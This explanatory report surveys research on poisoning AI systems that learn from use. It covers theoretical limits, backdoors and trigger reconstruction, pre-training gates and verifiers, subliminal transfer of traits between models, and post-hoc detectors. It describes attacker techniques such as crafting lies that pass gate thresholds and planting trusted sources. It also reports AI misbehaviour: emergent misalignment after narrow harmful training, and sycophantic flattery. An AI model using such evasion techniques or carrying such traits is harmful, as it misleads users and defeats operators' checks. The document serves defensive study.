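Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the set of rules is by the largest number of cases they can label in every possible combination. A thousand unrelated yes-or-no facts have a VC dimension of 1,000, because the learner cannot infer any of them from the others. If a million records cover these facts evenly, each fact has 1,000 records. An attacker who replaces 500 of one fact's records with false ones leaves the evidence for that fact tied, while changing only 0.05% of the data. The attacker could do this to any one of the thousand facts.

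Large language models can store a vast number of unrelated facts, so d is enormous and d × η exceeds 1 even when η is tiny, which means the theorem gives no guarantee for them. Some of their answers may still be safe, because the formula describes the worst kind of honest data and real facts often support one another.

The guarantee is weaker when honest sources disagree. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) studies the case in which no rule fits the honest data perfectly. It shows that the lowest achievable excess error, meaning the error beyond that of the best rule in the set, is about √(dη), ignoring logarithmic factors. If dη is 0.01, the excess error is about 10%, compared with an error of about 1% when some rule fits the honest data perfectly.

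Their explanation uses a coin. A learner sees many tosses and must predict one more, whose result the attacker already knows. A sensible learner predicts whichever side clearly leads, so as the share of heads grows, its probability of predicting heads must rise from near 0 to near 1. With η = 1%, this rise happens roughly between 40% and 60% heads. The attacker can shift the observed share by one percentage point either way, which divides the range into ten steps of two points, and at least one step must change the learner's probability by about a tenth. An attacker who sets the coin's bias at that step can raise the error by about ten percentage points by altering one toss in a hundred. A poisoner can exploit honest disagreement about a helpline number in the same way, perhaps when some branches still print the old one.

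A learner has to make some of its choices at random to do as well as √(dη). Chornomaz and colleagues use one that picks a rule at random, strongly favoring rules that make fewer errors on the data. A suitably designed learner keeps its guarantee even if the attacker can see the random numbers it will use. Hanneke and colleagues report that an attacker can raise the error of any learner without randomness to at least twice that of the best rule, while Chornomaz and colleagues describe the same work as showing that the error can approach 100%. The two descriptions agree when the best rule is wrong almost half the time, as when predicting flips of a nearly fair coin, because twice that error is almost 100%.

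### Poison that is true

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, proved that letting a system learn only true statements doesn't always protect it. Their attacker works online, meaning that examples arrive one by one and the attacker must decide whether to replace each one without knowing what will come later. Every replacement has a correct label. Even so, by replacing about √m of m examples, the attacker can make a failure almost certain if it already had some fixed chance of happening. For a million examples, that is on the order of 1,000 replacements, or 0.1%.

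Which examples a learner sees is partly luck, and an unlucky sample can mislead it even if every item is accurate. The attacker makes such a sample more likely by influencing which examples the learner sees. Suppose the retailer has separate phone numbers for sales and support, and the assistant sometimes confuses them. A run of true statements about the sales line could lead it to give that number to people who need support. A gate that checked each statement against the company directory would pass them all.

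The theorem applies only if the failure has a constant chance of occurring without the attack. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody give 1 in 1,000 as an example of a seemingly harmless weakness that an attacker can greatly amplify. The theorem doesn't apply if the honest data support one answer so strongly that the chance of failure shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. The attacker must also be able to run the learning algorithm and draw on correctly labelled examples, which is easier with an open model than with a company's private training system. The result shows that checking individual facts can't be a complete defence, but it doesn't show that people can mount such attacks on commercial products.

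### Planted patterns and natural ones

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that the cue shared by backdoored examples is just another feature of the data, and that a defender can't identify it as planted without assuming something about what clean data look like.

They make the case with image classifiers. In one demonstration, they pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in a training set. The pictures still looked plausible and their labels were still correct, but the trained model became more likely to call anything with a hat a cat. In another, they changed no training data and still found a trigger that counts as a backdoor by most definitions. The model had learned from ordinary pictures to associate a tennis ball with the label "tennis ball" so strongly that adding a small one to an unrelated picture changed the answer.

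The same ambiguity arises if the assistant gives a different helpline number to customers who mention a particular product. A fraudster could have taught it to do this, or the retailer might have a separate line for that product. The training conversations could be identical in both cases, and whether the behavior is harmful depends only on who owns the second number, which is a fact outside those conversations.

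Khaddaj and colleagues then show that existing defences all rely on some assumption and can fail when it is false.

| What the defence assumes | How the assumption can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples stand apart in the model's internal representations | An attacker who knows the defence designs examples that blend in |
| The cue has a particular size or shape | The cue is an ordinary object, such as a hat |
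| Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones | The attacker uses suitably designed examples with correct labels |
| Common features are enough for good accuracy | Many useful features appear in only a few examples |

They propose another assumption under which detection becomes possible again, which is that the planted cue is the strongest feature in the training data. To measure strength, let g(k) be the model's average performance on unseen examples with a feature when exactly k training examples contain it. The strength at k is

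s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A feature's strength is how much the model improves from one more training example containing it. A cue that controls a model's output after a few examples has high strength, while a common feature such as grass has little because one more picture of it changes almost nothing. The defence finds the examples that contain the strongest feature and removes them. Khaddaj and colleagues prove a guarantee for this approach and report that an efficient approximation worked against a range of standard attacks on image classifiers.

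The assumption that the planted feature is the strongest in the dataset is well chosen, because an attacker wants a strong backdoor. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor, and a defender would have no reason to remove the planted one first. But this defence can again remove rare facts. Khaddaj and colleagues' example of a strong feature is a rare dog breed, because each new picture of it improves the model quickly. If a dataset has no backdoor, or a weak one, a defender who removes the strongest feature may delete the honest examples that the model most needs.

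### Answers that a learner can vouch for

Despite these limits, a learner can still guarantee that some of its answers are correct. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) presents a learner that gives each answer with a robustness level η. The answer is guaranteed to be correct if the true rule is in the set of rules the learner considers and the attacker has corrupted no more than a share η of the training data. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knew the question in advance.

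In principle, the learner considers every rule that disagrees with at most a share η of its data. The true rule must be among them, because it fits all the honest examples and can disagree only with corrupted ones. If all these rules give the same answer to a question, that answer must be true. Otherwise, the learner does not guarantee any answer.

Suppose the retailer's assistant has 1,000 records and its operator is confident that at most 5% are corrupt. In 70 records the number ends in 01, and in 30 it ends in 02. Any rule that answers 02 disagrees with at least 70 records, or 7%, which is more than the attacker could have corrupted. The assistant can therefore guarantee that 01 is correct despite the conflicting records. Now suppose that only 40 records mention the number, and in all of them it ends in 01. A rule that answers 02 disagrees with just 4% of the records, so the attacker could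 have written all 40, and the assistant cannot guarantee that 01 is correct even though no record contradicts it.

Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner can do better. Wherever two low-error rules disagree, the data could have come from either, as in the two worlds of the helpline example. A poisoner can still make the learner withhold its guarantee on chosen questions. That may do enough damage if customers need an answer, though withholding an answer is usually less harmful than confidently giving a false one.

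This guarantee is stronger than the certified bounds from other methods, which show only that a limited attacker couldn't have changed an answer. An attacker can't change the answers of a spam filter that lets everything through, but the filter is wrong about every spam message. The stronger guarantee requires stronger assumptions: the operator has to know an upper limit on the share of corrupted data and believe that the true rule is among those considered. For a large neural network, some setting of the weights will usually fit nearly all the data and still answer a given question differently, so a network that followed this method strictly could guarantee very few answers.

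### What a poisoner cannot hide

If a defender can't always recognise a planted pattern, an attacker might try to plant one that nobody else could ever work out, using an idea from digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can easily produce valid signatures, but other people can't learn to forge one even after studying thousands. A backdoor with the same property would respond to an unlimited number of new cues that only the attacker could generate, so blocking the known ones would not disable it.

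Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of training data cannot build such a backdoor. Let V be the trigger rule, with V(x) = 1 if the input x should set off the backdoor and 0 if it shouldn't. The attacker supplies a sample S of inputs labelled according to V. For a language model, the "label" is the response that the model learns to give. Training on S produces a model, and a simple test B reads off whether the backdoor fires on an input. Kaneko then defines

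h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

This procedure takes labelled examples and predicts V on new inputs, so it is a learner for V. If the backdoor misses at most a share ε₁ of its triggers and fires on at most a share ε₀ of other inputs, h's error rate in predicting V is at most the larger of ε₀ and ε₁. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and recover the trigger rule just as accurately.

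The attacker therefore can't use ordinary training to install a rule that the defender can't learn. If training can learn the rule, the defender can learn it too, with no more examples than the attacker needed, and training can't install a rule that is too hard for any efficient method to learn. A secret key doesn't change this, because it can affect the weights only through the labels.

Kaneko tested both cases on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two trigger rules of the same mathematical form. The attack and the defender's reconstruction became more accurate together when the key was one secret position, but both did no better than chance when the key was drawn so that recovering the rule became a hard cryptographic problem.

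The theorem requires that the defender have full access to the model and know the training procedure, apart from V. The backdoor must work inside the model without consulting an outside service, and the training inputs must come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor is later judged. The theorem does not cover attackers who optimise the inputs themselves rather than just their labels, but Kaneko extends it to poisoned preference data, the kind that user votes produce. A malicious trainer who can set the weights or control the randomness of training poses a different threat, and earlier researchers have shown that such a trainer can plant cryptographically protected backdoors.

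The defender must already have a representative set of inputs that trigger the backdoor and inputs that don't, which is the hardest condition to meet in practice. An operator might collect these while investigating an incident, but will rarely have them beforehand. Kaneko states that the theorem is about reconstructing the trigger rule. It doesn't show that a defender can detect a backdoor, and removing one is a separate problem that may not require knowing the rule. The result doesn't contradict Khaddaj and colleagues, because a defender may be unable to find a backdoor by looking at the data and still be able to work out its rule once it has fired often enough.

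### Whether honest volume dilutes poison

Large products receive far more honest data than hostile data, which can protect them if the hostile share shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) proves that, under this condition, any set of rules that is learnable from clean data remains learnable under targeted attack. If the attacker keeps a constant share, however, the error can rise to 100% for some standard sets of rules.

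The number of attacks on a product can rise along with its number of users. This could happen, for example, with the web buttons that tried to write to assistants' memories.

Even when the hostile share shrinks, the guarantee covers most questions but not all of them. For the rest, more honest data protects an answer only if it bears on the same question. In the two-worlds example, suppose the retailer's assistant goes from one million honest conversations to ten million. If the helpline number comes up just as often as before, correct mentions rise from 1,000 to 10,000 and the attacker needs ten times as many false ones. But if all the new conversations are about a new range of shoes, there are still only 1,000 correct mentions, and the attacker needs no more false ones than before.

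A backdoor is the extreme case. If the attacker invents a cue that no honest user would ever type, the honest share p for inputs with that cue is zero, so no amount of ordinary data contradicts the poisoned examples. The attacker then needs only enough examples for the model to learn the pattern, and that number can be small. Khaddaj and colleagues cite work in which about 100 poisoned examples were enough for an effective attack on a large web-scraped dataset. The figure doesn't show how the number changes as models grow, but it shows that even a tiny percentage of poisoned data can be unsafe. The experiments with hostile votes also suggested this.

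More accurate models can be easier to poison. Gao and colleagues attacked several kinds of classifier on real datasets and found that those with the highest ordinary accuracy, including convolutional neural networks, tended to be more vulnerable to targeted poisoning. They suggest that flexible models fit their training data more closely, which makes them easier to confuse about one chosen case. Dropout and L2 regularization, two common ways to discourage such close fitting, did not help. A model that can learn a rare fact from a few honest examples also seems able to learn a false one from a few hostile examples.

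## How well do checks before learning work?

Data alone cannot always show which version of a disputed fact is true, so a gate has to use something else, such as the model's earlier knowledge or a trusted source. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (Metales and Grabenheinrich, 2026) tests several gates on the same stream of true and false claims. It is a small preprint from the company caaise GmbH, and all training ran on one laptop's graphics processor, so its comparisons between gates matter more than its exact percentages.

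Three open models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights learned short factual claims through a LoRA adapter. The true claims included 400 facts about invented people, such as a birthplace or profession, which no model could have known. Half the lies gave invented people false details, and the other half altered real facts that the model had right beforehand. Lies made up 30% of the stream in most runs and 50% in others. Some runs added 100 legitimate updates, altered real facts that the experiment treated as true. Claims arrived in batches of 16, and the adapter trained on those that passed the gates, along with some accepted earlier. A lie counted as learned if the model then ranked it above the true answer or, for invented people, above every other value on a list.

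### Surprise

Some recent methods for continual learning keep the inputs that a model finds least predictable, so that training concentrates on what is new. For a claim c, made up of a prompt x and an answer y of n tokens, surprise is

s(c) = −(1/n) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The score s is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives each token of the answer. Metales and Grabenheinrich's gate passes a claim if s is above 1, which for a one-token answer means a probability below about 37%.

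Suppose a retailer's assistant gives a 90% probability that the helpline number ends in 01 and a 0.1% probability that it ends in 02. If a customer says it ends in 01, the surprise is 0.1 and the gate skips the claim. If a customer says 02, the surprise is 6.9 and the claim goes into training, whether the customer is a fraudster or has just read a genuine announcement.

With the surprise gate alone, the model learned 99–100% of the lies about known facts and 68–86% of the lies about invented people. The researchers also trained a model on randomly chosen claims, taking as many from each batch as the surprise gate would have passed. That model learned 88.9% of the lies about known facts, compared with 99.5% for the surprise-gated model, because random selection sometimes skips lies that the gate would almost always pass.

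Lies made up about a quarter of the training claims under both methods, because nearly everything in this stream was new to the model. A surprise gate could do worse on real conversations, which mostly repeat familiar things. If 980 of 1,000 messages repeat known facts, ten state new facts and ten contain lies, the gate would skip the 980 and pass the other 20. Lies would then rise from 1% of the stream to half of the training data.

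The lies were less firmly learned than these rates suggest. The surprise-driven model stated 98% of the lies about known facts when it answered the original prompts freely, but at most 37% when the questions were rephrased.

### Conflict with the original model

Another gate holds back claims that contradict what the model knew before it learned anything from users. Its score is

g(c) = s₀(c) − s₀(ŷ)

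Here s₀ is surprise calculated with the original model, and ŷ is that model's own answer to the prompt. The gate holds back a claim when g is 6 or more. For a one-token answer, this means the claim is at least 400 times less likely than the model's answer. The claim that the helpline number ends in 02 scores 6.9 − 0.1 = 6.8, so the gate stops it. For a branch the model has never encountered, the probabilities might be 5% for 01 and 3% for 02. A claim of 02 is still surprising, but its conflict score is only 0.5, so it passes.

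Metales and Grabenheinrich first calculated the score with the current adapter switched on. That version held back 46% of true claims because the adapter had become overconfident about patterns it had recently learned. Using the original model to calculate the score solved the problem, but the gate then cannot protect anything the system has learned since, such as last month's new helpline number.

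The researchers used AUC, or area under the curve, to measure how well the score separates lies from true claims. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen true claim. If three lies score 9, 7 and 3 and three true claims score 8, 4 and 2, the lie scores higher in six of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.67. An uninformative score has an AUC of 0.5, and one that puts every lie above every true claim has an AUC of 1.

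The AUC for distinguishing lies about known facts from true new facts was 0.78 to 0.83 across the three models. The share of lies that a gate catches depends on its threshold, so AUC is not an accuracy. At a threshold of 6, the gate for the smallest model held back 76% of these lies and 27% of the true new facts. With this gate and no verifier, the model learned 24% of these lies, down from nearly all of them.

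The conflict score performed at about chance level on lies about invented people (AUC about 0.5), because the model knew nothing that these lies could contradict. It also barely separated lies about known facts from legitimate updates to known facts (AUC 0.53). Both contradict the original model, and the gate held back about three quarters of each. A simpler signal, the model's confidence in its own answer, ignores the claim but separated lies about known facts from new facts about as well as the conflict score did (AUC 0.80 to 0.88). The conflict score therefore mostly detects that a claim concerns something the model already knows. If the model's original training taught it something false, the gate will hold back the correction.

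### A verifier

A verifier labels each claim true or false. It assesses the statement itself, sometimes with a sentence from a trusted source, whereas the judges in Kongsilp's experiments interpreted customers' reactions. When the verifier made no mistakes, the model learned 86% of the new facts, more than under any other setup, and did not learn the lies.

Metales and Grabenheinrich then simulated verifiers that were right 60% to 90% of the time. The model learned nearly every lie that the verifier approved and very few that it rejected. Checking with a verifier before learning is therefore as reliable as the verifier. The verifier has more information than the learner only if it has its own evidence.

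Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was much stricter than the simulated verifiers. With sources available for half of the invented people, it approved only about two of the roughly 170 lies in each run. It also refused about half of the true claims, almost exactly those without a source.

Average accuracy can overstate this protection, because an attacker will choose the lies most likely to pass. An attacker with a copy of the original model can calculate the conflict score and submit only lies that score below 6. Only 23% of the lies about known facts scored that low. But when phi4, a 14-billion-weight model, was the verifier, 11.5% of these selected lies passed both gates, compared with 2.6% of all lies about known facts.

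### A route through trusted sources

To recover the updates that the conflict gate blocks, the researchers let the system learn a blocked claim without asking the verifier if a trusted source states the same value. The table shows the effect of adding each gate for the smallest model, with a simulated verifier that was right 90% of the time and sources for half of the claims.

| Gates in use | Lies about known facts learned | True updates learned | New facts learned | Lies per 1,000 claims trained on |
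|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 100% | 99% | 77% | 257 |
| Surprise and verifier | 18% | 90% | 81% | 44 |
| The same, plus conflict | 7% | 24% | 60% | 32 |
| The same, plus trusted sources | 9% | 62% | 72% | 24 |

When every claim had sources, the system learned 98% of the updates. The exception let in no lies, but the design guaranteed this because no lie had a matching source.

The researchers then let an attacker plant sources that matched some of the lies about known facts. With sources for 10% of those lies, lies rose from 23 to 35 per 1,000 training claims. With sources for 30%, they reached 65, compared with 41 when the system relied on the verifier alone, and the model stated 29% of these lies instead of 8%. The attacker could use the exception to get lies past the verifier. The companies that Microsoft caught writing to assistants' memories controlled their own websites, so they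 could do the same if a gate accepted any web page as a source.

### Testing after training

A system can also train first, test the result and roll back if something has become worse. Metales and Grabenheinrich's system tested the model on up to 200 known facts unrelated to the incoming claims. It measured how far the model's preference for the true answer over a false one had fallen, and restored the earlier adapter if the average fall was larger than clean learning normally causes.

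The test did not filter out lies. With a verifier that was right 60% of the time, it triggered about 26 rollbacks per run, yet lies made up 22.0% of the learned claims with the test and 22.2% without it. The share of new facts learned fell from 60% to 46%, because each rollback discarded the true claims in a batch along with the false ones. The researchers had built the test as their main protection and call the result disappointing.

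The test failed because a lie about one fact barely changes the model's answers about others. Suppose a retailer's assistant can answer questions about 10,000 facts and a test covers 200 of them. An altered fact has a 2% chance of being in the test. Even if the test includes it, the score falls by only half a percentage point, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation. A test built around each incoming claim might work better, but the researchers did not try one.

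Rollback looks more useful in *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026), a system from Fastino Labs in which a large language model retrains small models using records of their successes and failures. It excludes examples that would teach something false, such as a mathematics problem with swapped numbers, and turns milder errors, such as typos, into practice material. After retraining, it tests the new model on questions that the deployed model answered correctly, and keeps the old checkpoint if performance has fallen.

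The company tested the system on seven tasks, with three rounds of simulated usage records in which 15%, 25% and then 40% of the examples were harmful. On school mathematics problems, the model's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 81.2%, while the accuracy of a comparison model that trained on everything fell from 71.6% to 64.7%. A regression test is more likely to catch swapped numbers and false premises than isolated lies, because they can damage a skill that the model uses on many questions.

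The headline comparisons make the system's defences look stronger than they are. The deployed model's score could not fall, because the system was designed to keep the old checkpoint whenever a new one scored lower. The largest reported gap, 43 points on a trivia task, was already 39.5 points before any harmful data arrived. The comparison model then lost less than one point on that task, and it improved on a science task. Much of the advantage must therefore come from generally better preparation of the training data.

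A more controlled test gives clearer support for excluding corrupted examples. Every example had a correct answer, even when its question was corrupted. Accuracy was about 64% after training on all the examples, 71.2% after training only on the clean ones, and 72.2% with Pioneer Agent. The last two figures differ by about six questions out of 572, so most of the improvement came from excluding the corrupted examples. But the corruption was synthetic, and sorting real customers' mistakes into harmless and harmful ones is likely to be harder.

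### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

All these gates can miss harm that no individual item contains. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from another model's output even though the output never mentions it. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the standard experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers, then used the rest to train a "student", which started from the same model but never received the instruction. After training, the student named cats as its favourite animal more often than before.

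Systems that learn from use often train on a model's own answers. If one version of an assistant has a bad habit, its conversations on unrelated subjects could pass the habit to the next version, even if a verifier checked every sentence and found nothing false.

Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect, proved a theorem that helps explain it. According to Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, it shows that one small enough training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, if both started from the same weights. A simple case shows why. Let d be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd, where J describes how the output responds to each weight. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference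 changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and d is

dᵀ(ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖²

This is never negative, whatever the input is about, so the training can push the student towards the trait even on lists of numbers. The formula doesn't determine how strongly the trait will show.

Researchers disagree about when the effect occurs. Nief and colleagues found that it was strongest for adapters of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instructions. In one case, a student named wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it named them in 50% when the test used the same instructions as the training, but in only 13% when the test had none. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that numbers from an OLMo teacher did not pass on a preference for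 cats, dogs or tigers to a Qwen student.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer where those studies had not, both when they trained all the weights and between models that differed in starting weights, earlier training data, size or architecture. Transfer between different models was usually much weaker. In the Pythia family, 97% of students that shared the teacher's base model showed a stronger preference than any control, by a median of 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of earlier training data both differed, 19% did, by a median of 0.8 points. These were small models learning simple preferences, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often needed so much training that the student's general language ability suffered. Transfer therefore does not strictly require a shared base model,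 but successive versions of one product usually have one.

Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number. In Pythia models, this preserved 40% to 92% of the effect. A check that inspects one item at a time cannot detect such frequencies. However, earlier researchers removed most of the effect in larger chat models by shuffling the numbers, which keeps their frequencies the same, so the effect probably does not depend on frequencies alone.

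One defence compares sources with each other. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate teacher model on each source's data and has the teachers write new training answers together, one token at a time. If the teachers are all more likely than the base model to use a token, or all less likely, the method applies the smallest of their changes. Otherwise it keeps the base model's probability. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. For example, if the base model gives "panda" a 2% probability, one teacher gives it 40% and another still gives it 2%, the method keeps 2% before rescaling. A fresh student model then trains on the new answers.

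In the subliminal test, both sources taught the model to end its answers with a joke, but one also secretly taught a preference for pandas and the other a preference for eagles. The final student added the joke in 86% of its answers, and its preference for the two animals was only 0.55 percentage points above the base model's. The method assumes that the developer knows which source each example came from and that more sources teach the useful behaviour than any one unwanted behaviour. Narang and colleagues acknowledge that sources can agree and still be wrong, and that one person posing as several sources could fake agreement. The second weakness is serious for a product that lets anyone open several accounts.

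*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only one dataset. It penalises the student for departing from the base model's predictions, and the penalty starts at full strength and is later reduced. On number sequences, the method cut the average rise in the unwanted preference from 3.0 percentage points to 0.2. On worked mathematics problems, it cut the rise from 3.3 points to 0.9, and the average gain in mathematical accuracy was nearly as large as with ordinary training (22.2 points against 23.0), though one of the five models lost more than seven points of its gain. Rewording the training data was less reliable and often did not prevent the transfer. The penalty works only if the base model is sound, and after many rounds of learning, the model used as the base may already have the unwanted preference.

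Egan and colleagues study the case where nobody knows what the trait is. They train copies of one base model on several datasets from the same teacher and look for a similar change in the weights each time. Suppose a trait shifts the weights by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 in three runs, while a useful skill shifts them by 10, 2 and 6. Dividing the average by the variance gives 150 for the trait and about 0.6 for the skill, so the trait stands out even though its shifts are much smaller. The researchers exaggerate the consistent change until the model reveals the trait by mentioning it in unrelated answers, and then they remove the change. The method recovered animal preferences in a model with 7 billion weights. It would miss a trait that some datasets passed on much more strongly than others.

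### True news that gates refuse

The share of false claims a gate blocks means little unless we also know the share of true claims it accepts, because a gate that rejected everything would block every false claim. Metales and Grabenheinrich measured both for two real verifiers, phi4 and the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2.

| Type of claim | Accepted by phi4 | Accepted by Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
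| Lie about a known fact | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| Lie about an invented person | 0.5% | 0% |
| True new fact with a source | 99% | 65% |
| True new fact without a source | 0% | 0% |
| True update with a source | 30% | 40% |
| True update without a source | 4% | 1% |

Both verifiers were told that any source they saw was correct, yet they rejected most of the updates that came with one. The trusted-source exception raised the share of updates learned by the system from about 20% to 47%, but it depends on the sources being up to date. In runs with the simulated verifier, the share fell from 63% to 48% when 30% of the sources were outdated. If a retailer changes its helpline number but doesn't update its website, a gate that relies on the website will reject the new number.

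Much of what an assistant could usefully learn from its users, such as a customer's preferred delivery time, is not listed in any source, and these verifiers accepted no new fact without one. Requiring sources to agree can also block useful learning. When Narang and colleagues removed the joke from one of four sources, a rule that required all four to agree lost it completely, while a rule that required only three recovered it in 104 of 128 answers. In another experiment, however, the three-source rule let through 1 bad medical answer out of 80 when one source taught them, 13 when two did and 36 when three did.

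Metales and Grabenheinrich favour strict settings because holding back a true claim only delays it, but this reasoning holds only if someone reviews the claims in time. Until then, the assistant keeps giving customers the old number. Even with the trusted-source exception, about 180 claims per run stayed in the queue, and the researchers did not measure how much work it would take to review them.

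How strict a gate should be also depends on how common lies are. Suppose 1,000 claims contradict known facts, every true one has a source, and phi4 accepts them at the rates in the table. If 300 are lies, phi4 stops 282 of them and refuses 490 true updates. If ten are lies, it stops about nine and refuses 693 true updates.

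## How can harmful learning be noticed after it has happened?

Any gate that lets true news through will also let through some harmful claims, so operators have to check how the system has changed as well as what goes into it. They have four main kinds of detector.

| Detector | Input | Computation | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test suite, run after each update | Prepared questions with known answers | Compares the system's answers with the key | A score for each subject | Misses whatever the questions leave out |
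| Live monitoring | Real conversations, tool calls and users' reactions | Compares current rates with normal ones | An alarm when a rate moves | Misses harm that nobody reacts to |
| Inspection of activations | Numbers inside the model as it answers | Measures movement in a direction linked to a trait | A drift score for each trait | Misses traits that nobody has linked to a direction |
| Memory audit | The records an agent retrieves and its current task | Estimates whether a record would lead the agent astray | A risk score for each record | Misses records that look ordinary or act together |

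Suppose the retailer's assistant has learned the false helpline number. A test suite would catch the error only if it included a question about the number and the correct answer. Live monitoring might miss it, because customers thank the assistant and leave. The first sign could be a drop in calls to the real line. The model's activations would probably look normal, since it gives the wrong number just as helpfully as it would give the right one. A memory audit could find the exact record, but only if the number is in a memory store and something marks it as wrong.

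### Rare faults

A test suite can ask the right question and still miss a fault that appears only occasionally. Suppose the assistant gives the false number in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, at random. The probability that n independent trials all miss it is

(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

For a 95% chance that the fault appears at least once, this probability must fall to 5%, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

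The operator therefore needs about 30,000 test conversations for each checkpoint. A product that releases a checkpoint every five hours, as Cursor has done, would need about 144,000 a day. The fault is still worth finding, because in a service with a million conversations a day it would mislead 100 people daily.

The calculation assumes that trials are independent and resemble real use. Thousands of rewordings of the same ten questions provide much less evidence than the same number of independent trials, and no number of trials will reveal a backdoor if testers never type the cue that triggers it. A person or program must also recognise the one bad answer among 30,000.

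### False alarms

A busy product quickly produces 30,000 real conversations, so live monitoring can find faults that a test suite is too small to catch. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery only after release, and Cursor saw through monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits. Both faults were common, and false alarms become the main difficulty when faults are rare.

Suppose a system makes 1,000,000 updates, such as writes to memory, and 100 of them are harmful. A detector has 95% sensitivity, which means that it flags 95% of harmful updates, and it also flags 1% of harmless ones:

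- harmful updates flagged: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- harmless updates flagged: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, staff will spend about 1,700 hours reviewing them and still miss five harmful updates. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500.

Running a second detector with the same error rates on the flagged updates would leave about 90 harmful and 100 harmless ones. This estimate holds only if the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. If both react to unusual wording, the second will repeat many of the first one's false alarms.

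### Changes outside the declared purpose

A test suite needs the right answers. An operator can do without them by comparing a new checkpoint with the one it replaces, and Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, turn this comparison into a guarantee. Before training, the developer declares a region E of inputs where the update is supposed to change the model's decisions. The developer also publishes a digital fingerprint of the declaration, so that nobody can redraw the region later. After training, the old and new models answer the same real inputs. The update's leakage is

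λ(E) = P(the two models decide differently | the input is outside E)

The developer gets a certificate by showing, with at most a 5% risk of error, that leakage is below a chosen tolerance ε. Regulators already accept something similar in principle. For example, the EU AI Act does not require a system to be reassessed after learning changes it, if the developer specified those changes in the original assessment.

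When no decision outside the region changes, any valid test needs about ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ε) samples, where ε is the tolerance. This formula, which gave 30,000 trials above, gives 149 samples for a tolerance of 2%. Usama and Qadir's tests need 172 samples if the developer fixes the tolerance in advance and 451 otherwise. Both tests remain valid if the operator checks the results continuously.

Ordinary updates leak far too much to qualify for such a certificate. The researchers trained models for narrow purposes and tested them on multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains. The table gives results for a Qwen model with 7 billion weights.

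| Purpose of the update | Gain inside the declared region | Decisions changed outside it | Changed outside it, with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better medical answers | 2.2 points | 9.9% | 3.3% |
| Better legal answers | 8.1 points | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Filing science news under business | 82.7 points | 21.8% | 1.6% |

The medical update would have passed an ordinary accuracy test, because accuracy outside medicine rose by 1.1 points. But 7.7% of answers there had switched between right and wrong, and the switches mostly cancelled out. None of the three updates was certified, even at a 5% tolerance, without anchoring, a training penalty for departing from the old model's decisions on unlabelled questions in the same format. Anchoring allowed all three to be certified on both main models after 200 to 1,750 samples, though in some cases the penalty was stronger than in the table.

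The certificate covers only where a model changed, not whether the change was good. If the retailer declares that an update concerns contact details, the certificate doesn't apply to a false helpline number, because the number falls inside the declared region. If the retailer declares that the update concerns deliveries, every answer about the helpline could still change without exceeding a 5% tolerance for changes outside the region. In one experiment, an update changed 5.3% of all decisions outside its region but about 90% of those on one group of neighbouring facts.

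The method doesn't yet work for open-ended chat. Processing the same prompts in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's replies, enough to hide any leakage of a few per cent. The bounds also add up over successive updates, so bounds of 5% each guarantee nothing after 20 updates, or about four days at one update every five hours.

### Harm far from the lesson

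The most worrying form of leakage is emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model on narrow misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code, could make it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Researchers have since produced the same effect by training models on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations, according to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026). A developer who tested the insecure-code model only on programming would miss its misbehaviour on other subjects.

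*Where is the Mind?* (2026) offers an explanation for why training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in general. Training could teach the model only to write insecure code, or it could shift the model towards a generally malicious character that also writes insecure code. The general shift reduces the training error faster, so gradient descent is more likely to produce it.

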